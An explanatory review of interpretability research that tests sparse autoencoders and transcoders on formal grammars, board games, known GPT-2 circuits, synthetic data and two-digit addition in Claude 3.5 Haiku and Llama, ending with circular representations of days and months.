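Later work has added reasons to doubt the method. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that some ways of combining concepts could hide important features from this kind of search altogether. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders wrongly assume that activations at different points in a text are independent. A physics article remains about physics for thousands of tokens, but the autoencoder processes each token separately and incurs the full sparsity penalty each time. A dictionary that could represent the topic once and carry it forward would be less likely to attach it to every "the".

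## Tests on grammars, board games and known circuits

Nobody has a list of the variables a language model uses when it processes a news article, so a researcher who labels a feature from its activating texts has nothing independent to check the label against. Bricken and colleagues could check their labels for Arabic and DNA features because simple rules can identify such text, but these are yes-or-no properties. To test features for quantities that change from token to token, researchers turned to tasks in which a short program can compute the correct state at every step. Some train small models on formal grammars or records of board games. Others use an existing model and a task whose mechanism earlier work has traced.

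The known state describes the task, and a model can produce correct output in a way nobody anticipated, without representing that state. A dictionary that lacks the expected feature is therefore not necessarily flawed.

### Brackets, counters and parts of speech

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three artificial languages. The simplest, Dyck-2, consists of balanced sequences of round and square brackets, so it includes "[()]" but not "([)]". A program can check such a string with a stack, as *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes the top one when the matching closing bracket arrives. The depth is the number of brackets on the stack. For an eight-bracket string, the values after each token are:

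| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bracket that may close next | `)` | `]` | `)` | `)` | `)` | none | `]` | none |

A true depth feature must have the same value at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, although all four tokens are different. It must also return to zero at positions 6 and 8, while the count of opening brackets keeps rising. Depth alone isn't enough to write valid strings, because the model also needs to represent which bracket is on top of the stack. Positions 2 and 4 both have depth two, but if the next token is a closing bracket, it must be square after position 2 and round after position 4.

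The transformers had two layers and produced valid strings more than 99% of the time. Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders on the output of the first layer and compared promising features with the true state. In the bracket model, where the mean depth was 8.3, one feature fired at depth 11 or more, with a correlation of 0.92. Others fired when no bracket of a particular type was open. Another feature's value at each opening bracket determined its value at the matching closing bracket.

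These features carry information about the stack, but none of them represents the exact depth. A feature with a threshold at 11 separates shallow stacks from deep ones but doesn't distinguish a depth of 12 from 15. The dictionary was also barely sparse, since it allowed 128 of its 1,024 features to be active at once, as many as the activation vector has entries.

The second language, Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front. A program can parse it by counting how many expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1, and a token that takes n arguments changes it by n − 1. In `bin 3 un 5`, where `bin` takes two arguments and `un` takes one, the count goes to 2, 1, 1 and 0. One feature fired when exactly one expression was missing, with a correlation of 0.97. The tokens where this happens have little else in common, so this feature is better evidence of a symbolic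 variable than the part-of-speech features from the third language, a fragment of English. The part-of-speech features had correlations between 0.93 and 0.999, but each part of speech was a fixed list of ten words, so a feature could match "adjective" perfectly by responding to ten tokens.

Whether such features appeared depended heavily on how the autoencoder was trained. The table shows how often the model still produced valid strings when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations, averaged over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

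| Language | L1 penalty, no normalization | TopK, no normalization | TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 0.01% | 49% | 0.06% |
| Expr | 33% | 99.9% | 0% |
| English | 0.3% | 92% | 0.4% |

The averages include badly chosen settings, so they understate what a carefully tuned autoencoder could do. But researchers have no grammar to check against in a real language model, so they would find it harder to notice that a choice as minor as normalization had ruined the dictionary.

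Menon and colleagues then tested whether the model used the features. They fixed the "one expression missing" feature at zero, at its highest observed value and at the negative of that value, and let the model finish four incomplete expressions. These needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many at every setting. Fixing the adjective feature at a range of values did not change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences.

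Their explanation is that an autoencoder's training doesn't require its features to affect the model's output. Earlier work on image autoencoders had proved that infinitely many sets of variables can account for the same data equally well, so the set an autoencoder learns depends on details of its training. The model may also store the count along several directions, so that changing one feature leaves the count intact. The experiment therefore shows only that the model doesn't rely on this feature for its count.

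To encourage causal features, the team added a third term to the loss. Let l₁ and l₂ be the feature activations at two similar tokens in the same string, and let g be the rest of the computation, from the features to the logits. The extra term is the squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

for a random λ between 0 and 1. In words, blending the features of two tokens should blend the model's predictions in the same proportion. With this term, raising the adjective feature did make the model write more nouns, the only words that can follow an adjective in this grammar. The share of grammatical sentences also fell sharply.

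The new term worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. The same kinds of words can follow these wherever they occur, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The term favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, but the model needs attention for counters and stacks, and attention is far from linear. As a result, the method found no interpretable features in the models for the bracket and arithmetic languages, the two that most require symbolic computation.

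These models were tiny, and features in other models are not necessarily inert. The Arabic feature in the one-layer study, for example, changed the output just as its label predicted. But in other models too, even a correlation of 0.97 with the correct variable is no evidence that the model uses the feature.

### Chess and Othello

A board position has many variables at once, so researchers can use it to measure how much of a state a dictionary recovers. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the Othello model used in much of this work. The model was trained on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules, and Othello has far too many possible games to memorize. Researchers later recovered the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples.

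Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on this model and as many on a similar chess model. They listed every possible fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", which gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 facts for chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 for Othello. They then scored the dictionaries in two ways, both using the F1 score:

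F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A feature fires when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Precision P is the share of the feature's firings in which the fact is true, and recall R is the share of true cases in which the feature fires.

*Coverage* is the average F1 score of the single best feature for each fact. A dictionary scores 1 only if every fact has a feature that matches it perfectly. *Board reconstruction* uses features in combination. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every feature that indicates some fact with a precision of at least 0.95. They then predict the boards in another 1,000 games, counting a fact as true if any of its features fires, and average the F1 scores of the predicted boards.

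Suppose three features fire for a knight on f3, each in a different third of the positions where it is there and never anywhere else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5, and coverage for this fact is 0.5. Together they identify the knight every time, so reconstruction is perfect. The best scores from the experiment show a similar gap:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
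|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the features reflect something the model learned. The probe's scores show that a simple weighted sum of the activations can recover nearly every fact about the board. The dictionaries captured most of this information but spread it over features for particular configurations, so typically no single feature meant "knight on f3". A reader could reconstruct the board from such a dictionary, but would have to combine several features to recover each fact.

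Some features represented something more abstract than the contents of a single square, such as one that fired when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. Interpretable features also tended to describe the board relative to the player about to move, with "my king" instead of "the white king". The team used only positions before White's move, because otherwise a feature for "my knight" would look like a poor match for "white knight". This shows how much the scores depend on which facts the researchers list, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

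The scores measure what the features represent, not whether the model uses them. Earlier experiments changed the Othello model's predicted moves by altering its internal board, which shows that the model uses the board but not that it uses any individual feature. Board games also differ from text. Dozens of squares can be occupied at once, whereas sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that few concepts are present at a time. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that dictionary features are active far more densely in an Othello model than in language models.

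### Editing a name in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers found that some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) detect which name occurs twice and where, and that others then copy the remaining name to the output. The task's three known variables are therefore the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and the order of the two names.

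Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, first built a dictionary using labels to see what was achievable. The direction for "indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. The overall average plus one such direction for each of the three variables approximates the activation well. To change Mary to Anna, they subtract Mary's direction and add Anna's. In over 80% of cases, these edits gave the same prediction as substituting the activation from a prompt that contained the other value.

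Sparse autoencoders did worse, even those trained only on sentences of this kind. Swapping up to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, it often took 32 or more changed features to have a noticeable effect, and the edits sometimes replaced almost everything the autoencoder had reconstructed. These autoencoders gave no better control than a task-specific one whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values.

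Even so, both kinds of autoencoder contained many features that matched the known variables, and these features fitted the established role of each attention head. In the autoencoders trained on the task, keeping only the features with a good label preserved much of the model's performance. But the features didn't isolate each variable well enough to replace one name cleanly.

At one attention head, both names are present in the activation and affect the output about equally, but the autoencoders consistently found features for the indirect object and few for the subject. This happened because the directions for the indirect object were slightly longer. When Makelov and colleagues shortened them, more subject features appeared. They call this effect *feature occlusion*. Reconstruction error depends on the size of a component, so the dictionary can leave out a slightly smaller component even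 if the model depends on it just as much.

Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, and methods have improved since 2024. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to arithmetic and multiple-choice questions and to models with up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark takes the value of a proposed variable from one prompt, inserts it into the model's run on another, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from pairs of prompts which directions to exchange. This is unsurprising, since it trains on much the same task as the test. Autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. This result is more damaging, because autoencoders are meant to improve on those entries.

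*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components achieved substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. Some variables may therefore be hard to capture with any set of fixed directions, even those of a better-trained autoencoder.

### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 Small also completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. This makes a demanding test for features because the rule depends on two numbers. A feature that implements "greater than" should promote years above a threshold that rises with the starting year. If the threshold stays fixed, the feature merely favours large numbers. If the feature has an effect for only one starting year, it works like an entry in a lookup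 table.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied a transcoder to the MLP most involved in the task. When the researchers kept only a few units and zeroed the rest, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. This advantage held for fewer than 24 features. The 24th feature promoted all years about equally and made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

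Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the test with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 features. The researchers picked influential features from the attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and computed each one's grid over about 100 starting years. In ordinary text, the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" seemed to compare years, because it fired before the larger years in a passage, once before a date in Roman numerals. In the grid, however, it promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, favouring 62 even when the war began in 1790.

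Other features were much narrower. One had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire compares the narrowest features to special-case lookups. Many of them together could implement the correct rule without any single feature representing it, but a graph drawn for one prompt would show only the few that apply to that prompt.

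Another feature promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones. In ordinary text, it fired between contrasting terms, for example on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposition. A feature with two unrelated functions would produce the same evidence, and the researchers report no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

Goodfire concludes that the transcoder found relevant structure but gave a less clean account than the neurons did. This may be partly because the features were chosen from a single prompt. The grids also count only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through other features, which may explain why they don't match the texts that activate the feature.

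### Data with known features

When a dictionary misses a variable in GPT-2, the autoencoder may have failed to find it, or the model may not represent it as a single direction. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by generating artificial activations from directions they choose.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent designs, including JumpReLU, recovered almost none, although their reconstructions captured about 67% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost none of its features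 match the true directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

The test is harsh because two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active directions can easily make an inactive one look almost half as strong as a real one. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a larger space, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and added structure that language seems to have. Some directions tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features because a real model probably represents more concepts than any dictionary can hold.

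The best design here was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which favours general features by requiring the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations alone. Its features detected the true directions with an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap on game boards, but in this test every variable is a direction by construction, so nonlinear representation can't be the cause. Part of the gap may come from the small dictionary, which encourages features that mix several directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a problem for autoencoders to solve rather than a flaw in the test, since the dictionaries used for real models are also too small.

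Matryoshka autoencoders were among the designs that recovered fewer than a tenth of the directions in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. So which design looks best depends on the assumptions behind the artificial data, such as the number of directions, how much they overlap and how often they occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a real language model.

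## Features that carry out addition

Two-digit addition is useful for studying features in language models because there are only 10,000 problems, all with known answers. Researchers can record what a feature does on all of them, which is impossible for ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues used addition to test their cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on their smaller 18-layer model. Their main example is how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They used the "calc:" prefix for both models because the 18-layer model is much better at sums that start with it. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traced some of the same features in other kinds of text.

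### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers run the model on "calc: a+b=" for every a and b from 0 to 99 and record the feature's activation on the equals sign. They then draw the results as a square, with a on one axis and b on the other. They call this an operand plot, since the operands are the two numbers in the sum. Different properties produce different shapes:

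| The feature responds to | Shape in the operand plot |
|---|---|
| a first number near 36 | one band parallel to an axis |
| a first number that ends in 6 | ten evenly spaced lines parallel to an axis |
| a sum near 92 | one diagonal band |
| a sum that ends in 5 | evenly spaced diagonal lines |
| a first number that ends in 6 and a second that ends in 9 | a grid of separate points |

An operand plot can show which label fits a feature when the texts that activate it fit several. A feature that often fires just before "95" might respond to a sum of exactly 95, to any sum in the nineties, or to any sum that ends in 5. In the plot, these would appear respectively as a single diagonal line, a diagonal band and a series of diagonal lines. The plot fully describes what the feature does on the equals sign in two-digit addition, but it doesn't show the feature's activity in other text.

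### Two routes to 95

Features on the two numbers represent their last digits, approximate sizes and exact values. The attribution graph then splits into separate paths.

One route handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which in turn activates features for sums that end in 5. The researchers write the adding feature as `_6 + _9`, where the underscore stands for any digit. They call it a lookup-table feature, meaning that it translates a property of the two numbers into a property of their sum.

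The other route estimates the approximate size of the sum. A feature for "add something near 57" helps activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a route of intermediate precision. Together, the routes activate features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the correct answer.

Finding the sum requires both kinds of information. A last digit of 5 allows 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195, while the size allows a range of neighbouring numbers, of which only 95 ends in 5. The size route can be imprecise because it only has to distinguish between candidates that are ten apart.

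To add 36 and 59 by the method taught at school, we add 6 + 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9 for the tens digit. No step in Haiku's graph corresponds to the carry. Haiku still gets 9 rather than 8 because its estimate of the size of 36 + 59 already includes the extra ten.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carry. They computed the graph for the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku's description is poor evidence of how it adds. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but having learned to do them through training that adjusted its internal circuits.

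A graph for one prompt could show a mechanism specific to that prompt, as some of Goodfire's features for the greater-than task did. To check, Ameisen and colleagues took the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems and calculated the connections between them directly from the transcoder's weights. Most connections made sense given the operand plots. Features for a single number fed lookup-table features, which fed features for the sum. The calculation leaves out effects that pass through attention, but it shows that the same arrangement exists for other sums. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

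Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, including addition, from these successes.

### Why addition needs a lookup table

Ameisen and colleagues show that a model can't go in one step from separate information about two numbers to a feature that fires whenever their sum ends in 5, even though such a feature might seem simpler than a table of digit pairs.

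A transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the result is above a threshold. If some inputs depend on the first number x and the others on the second number y, the weighted sum has the form

f(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c

where p and q can be any functions and c is a constant. Suppose we want a feature for "sum = 5". It has to fire on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. But whatever p and q are,

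f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides equal p(1) + p(2) + q(3) + q(4) + 2c. If both terms on the left are above the threshold, so is their average. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. In the operand plot, the four problems are the corners of a small square, and a feature that fires on two opposite corners must fire on at least one of the others.

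The constraint rules out a diagonal line but allows the grid of `_6 + _9`. Suppose a first number that ends in 6 contributes 1, a second number that ends in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature then fires on 36 + 59, where the contributions total 2, but not on 36 + 58, where they total 1. It also fires on 16 + 29 and on the other two corners, 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which match the pattern too. A feature in a later layer can then add up the lookup-table features for `_6 + _9`, `_7 + _8`, `_0 + _5` and the other pairs to detect any sum that ends in 5.

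Lindsey and colleagues compare these features to the addition table for one-digit numbers, which many people know by heart. The table has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits doesn't matter. The researchers describe the `_6 + _9` feature as responding to either order. But unless an earlier step has already combined the digits, a feature that fires on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, so the label may leave out some of the inputs that activate the feature.

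The argument also depends on how the model's MLPs work. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the lookup-table features to the architecture of both the model and the transcoder. But many recent models, including Llama, have gated MLPs, in which each neuron applies a smooth function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another. Multiplication avoids the constraint. For example, if s is the sum of the two numbers, a neuron could multiply 5.5 − s by s − 4.5. The result is 0.25 when s is 5 and negative for every other whole number. The smooth function would change the size of these values but not their signs.

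Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that appear to use multiplication in a similar way. When the model adds hours to a clock time, one neuron's first factor is active if the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is active if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The neuron combines the two inputs much as a lookup-table feature does. A transcoder has no such multiplication, even when the model it imitates does, so it could show two steps, a lookup and then a sum, where a gated model needs only one step.

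### Suppressing parts of the calculation

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing groups of features in Haiku and observing its answer to 36 + 59. They set each feature to the negative of its normal value, a stronger change than ablation.

| Features suppressed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "ends in 6" on the first number | 98 |
| "ends in 9" on the second number | 91 |
| `_6 + _9` | spread over a range of about 5 |
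| sums whose last two digits are 95 | spread over a wider band |

Suppressing "ends in 6" also suppressed the later features for the last digit, but left the size route mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit. Replacing the missing digit with the remaining one would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would not explain the result of suppressing "ends in 9", where 6 + 6 should lead to 92 and the model gave 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The negative values used to suppress features never occur in normal operation, so a particular wrong digit may be a side effect of the method.

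The experiments are better evidence that the two routes are separate. Suppressing the approximate-size features on both numbers weakened the later size features but didn't affect the last-digit route. The result for `_6 + _9` also gives a rough idea of how precise the rest of the calculation is. Without the lookup, the model could still narrow the answer to about five neighbouring numbers, which is enough to choose between candidates ten apart.

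Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the network at its altered values, so features in those layers are bound to change as the graph predicts. They therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

### The same feature in citations and star tables

Many of the texts that activate the `_6 + _9` feature contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found that the context in these texts often called for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gave a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

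In one example, a table of astronomical observations lists start and end times. Earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one starts at minute 6. The feature fires where the model has to predict the end time, minute 45. It also fires in a table of monthly costs that rise by a nearly constant amount.

Addition features also appear in less obvious cases, such as academic citations. One text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model must predict the publication year that follows. The volumes are numbered by year, counting from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that the researchers recognized from simple sums, along with features for when the journal was founded.

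Suppressing `_6 + _9` changed the predicted year, mostly through its effect on the later features for sums. Replacing `_6 + _9` with `_9 + _9` changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

This is much better evidence for a symbolic variable than a correlation on sums alone. A feature that responded to a surface cue, such as the characters "36+59", would not fire in a citation. The swap also tests whether the model uses the value the feature carries. The output changes to a specific number that the researchers could predict, whereas changing the counting feature in Menon and colleagues' grammar models had no effect. But the citation test covers only one swap, and the graphs don't show how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

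Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result, as when it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features that respond to the type of expression favour the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this may be a general strategy, in which many calculations use the same lookup-table features and the context determines how the result is used.

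### A bag of heuristics or a circuit for each digit

Earlier work on neurons found something similar. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to simple patterns in the operands or the result, such as an approximate range or a remainder (the last digit, for example). Each neuron only weakly indicates the answer, but together they identify it. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent algorithm.

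Ameisen and colleagues mostly agree. They find the same two kinds of pattern in their features, and they too conclude that the model combines several heuristics and does not follow a single procedure. Their lookup-table features add a link between the patterns in the operands and those in the result, which makes the collection more organized than the word "bag" suggests. (A geometric account, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), has the model place numbers on a helix and add them by a "Clock" algorithm.)

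Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, each of which works out its own digit of the answer independently. To find these groups, they gave models three-digit sums and looked for neurons whose activity reliably varied with the digits in one position. They then copied the activity of one group from one sum into another.

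Researchers ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231, which equals 578, but replaced the activity in the group that handles the units digit with its activity from 261 + 512, which equals 773. The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed. Llama 3 8B reads a number such as 347 as a single token, so the separation into digits must come from its internal processing.

The intervention worked only some of the time. This table shows how often it changed the model's answer to exactly the intended one:

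| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The groups were also very large, including about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B. The selection method picks any neuron whose activity varies with a digit, even if the model can add without it.

In Haiku, the tens digit seems to come from an estimate of the whole sum's size. Intervening on Llama often changed the tens digit without disturbing the hundreds, which would be hard if Llama worked the same way. The two accounts differ most over carries, since a model that handles each digit separately has to pass a carry from one position to the next. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but their main experiments excluded carries, so the digits in those problems were independent.

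### Addition in single neurons of Llama

Arora and colleagues looked for the features of Haiku's circuit among the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran all 10,000 two-digit problems and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's answer on each one. Then they scored how well each neuron's contribution distinguished answers with a particular last digit from the rest. The score is the probability that the neuron's contribution is higher on a random problem whose answer has that last digit than on a random problem whose answer doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

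For each of the ten digits, the best neuron scored between 0.94 and 0.999. Plots of the contributions showed the same diagonal lines as Haiku's features for the last digit of the sum. To check for false positives, Arora and colleagues searched for neurons that track the remainder of the sum after division by other numbers from 2 to 9. They found clear examples only for 2 and 5, which divide ten. For numbers that share no factor with ten, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed near chance. Neurons for the tens digit had noisier patterns, and they suggest that these neurons may respond to the approximate size of the sum. If so, Llama resembles Haiku in tracking the last digit precisely and the size approximately.

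None of the automatically written descriptions of these neurons mention remainders. One neuron tracks answers ending in 7, but its description refers to years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents, so anyone who relied on it would think the neuron detects historical dates.

Arora and colleagues replicated the features for digits of the sum, but not the lookup-table features. They also estimated the contribution scores rather than measuring them by removing the neurons.

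Feucht and colleagues supply that evidence for the base version of the model. They used distributed alignment search, the method that did best on the MIB benchmark, to find the part of the residual stream that holds the sum after layer 18. They selected the 28 neurons in that layer's MLP that write most strongly to it, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons that deal with size.

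The same neurons contribute when the model adds months, weekdays and hours. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, some of the probability in the model's answers to questions about months moved to neighbouring months. Suppressing the `_6 + _9` feature in Haiku had a similar effect on two-digit sums. In both cases, the remaining features or neurons still indicated roughly the right answer.

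Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested whether transcoders find this mechanism. They took transcoders for layer 18 and selected features in the same way that Feucht and colleagues had selected neurons. The selection from a transcoder with 131,072 features contained 87. Of these, 63 had an output direction close to that of one of the 28 neurons, part of a general pattern in which many transcoder features match single neurons. The other 24 matched less closely. The researchers then subtracted each group's contribution from the MLP's output:

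| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| nothing | 94.3% |
| the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| all 87 features | 30.6% |
| only the 63 that closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| only the other 24 | no noticeable change |

Removing the 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so the transcoder has captured most of the mechanism. The 63 features that closely match neurons also have operand plots similar to those of their neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the other 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. Only ten of these 24 are active on addition problems, and those ten resemble a mixture of many neurons.

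But if the 24 features did nothing, removing all 87 should leave accuracy near 75%, not 30.6%. The paper does not explain the gap, and its main text attributes the entire drop to the features that match neurons. The two groups may carry overlapping information, so that removing the smaller group has little effect while the larger one remains. In that case, an ablation with no effect would be weak evidence that a feature is an artefact. Researchers could test this by removing the ten active features after removing the 63.

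### How far this is symbolic computation

The last-digit route fits the definition of symbolic computation well. It acts on a variable with ten possible values, doesn't depend on the other digits, and combines two values according to a fixed lookup table. The same feature works in sums, tables and citations, and swapping one entry for another changes the output as expected from the lookup table. The route is still symbolic even though the model memorized the lookup table, since a person who adds on paper also remembers that 6 + 9 makes 15.

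The features on the size route, by contrast, respond to overlapping ranges, and their labels are approximate. Estimating a sum of 95 as "near 92" would be an error in a symbolic procedure, but here the last digit corrects it. Haiku's method for 36 + 59 therefore combines an exact rule for the last digit with an estimate for the rest.

The school method of addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same small step for each digit and passes on a carry. A method that combines the last digit with an estimate needs the estimate to be accurate to within about five, however large the numbers are. This is easy for two-digit sums, but for 48,213 + 36,549 it requires an error of less than one part in 10,000. A model that gets such sums right in a single step probably also needs some way to compute the middle digits. The tens-digit neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found when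 studying three-digit sums could be part of this, but without a way to pass on carries they would give the wrong digit whenever the units add up to ten or more.

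## Numbers and dates represented as circles

The last digit of a sum is cyclic, since 0 comes after 9, and so are days of the week and months of the year. If a model placed the days along a line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the calendar. On a circle, with the days about 51° apart, every day is equally far from the one before and the one after. Specifying a position on a circle takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle, so the model needs two dimensions, whereas a single dictionary feature can only vary in strength along one direction.

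In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a test for whether such a representation is a single feature. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail the test, because knowing a place's latitude may not help much in predicting its longitude. A circle passes because its two coordinates depend on each other (when the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0) and neither is zero at most positions.

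### What a dictionary does with a circle

A few features could reconstruct every point on a circle, but most points would need two of them to be active at once. With a separate feature for each short arc, one active feature could reconstruct each point, which would reduce the L1 penalty. A dictionary might merge "the" with "physics" for the same reason.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders only on points on a circle, which is an example of a manifold, or curved structure. As the number of available features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoders divided the circle into more and shorter arcs, each with its own feature. Adding features kept reducing the loss slightly, and the circle could take up dozens of them before the loss levelled off. Each arc feature, examined on its own, would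 look like a sensible discrete concept.

Dividing a circle into arcs may also leave fewer features for other concepts. In one of the team's simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million concepts because a single common manifold took up most of the remaining features. The team doesn't know whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders divided the circle less finely. Points in the circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 vary in this way.

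### Circles for days and months

Features that cover arcs of one circle all lie in the same plane, so many of them should have similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this to search for circles without deciding in advance what the circles would represent. They took features from existing GPT-2 autoencoders and from autoencoders they trained on Mistral 7B, and grouped those with similar decoder directions. For each group, they reconstructed the activations from its features alone and plotted the result. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week in order around one circle, the months around another, and the years of the twentieth century around a third. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

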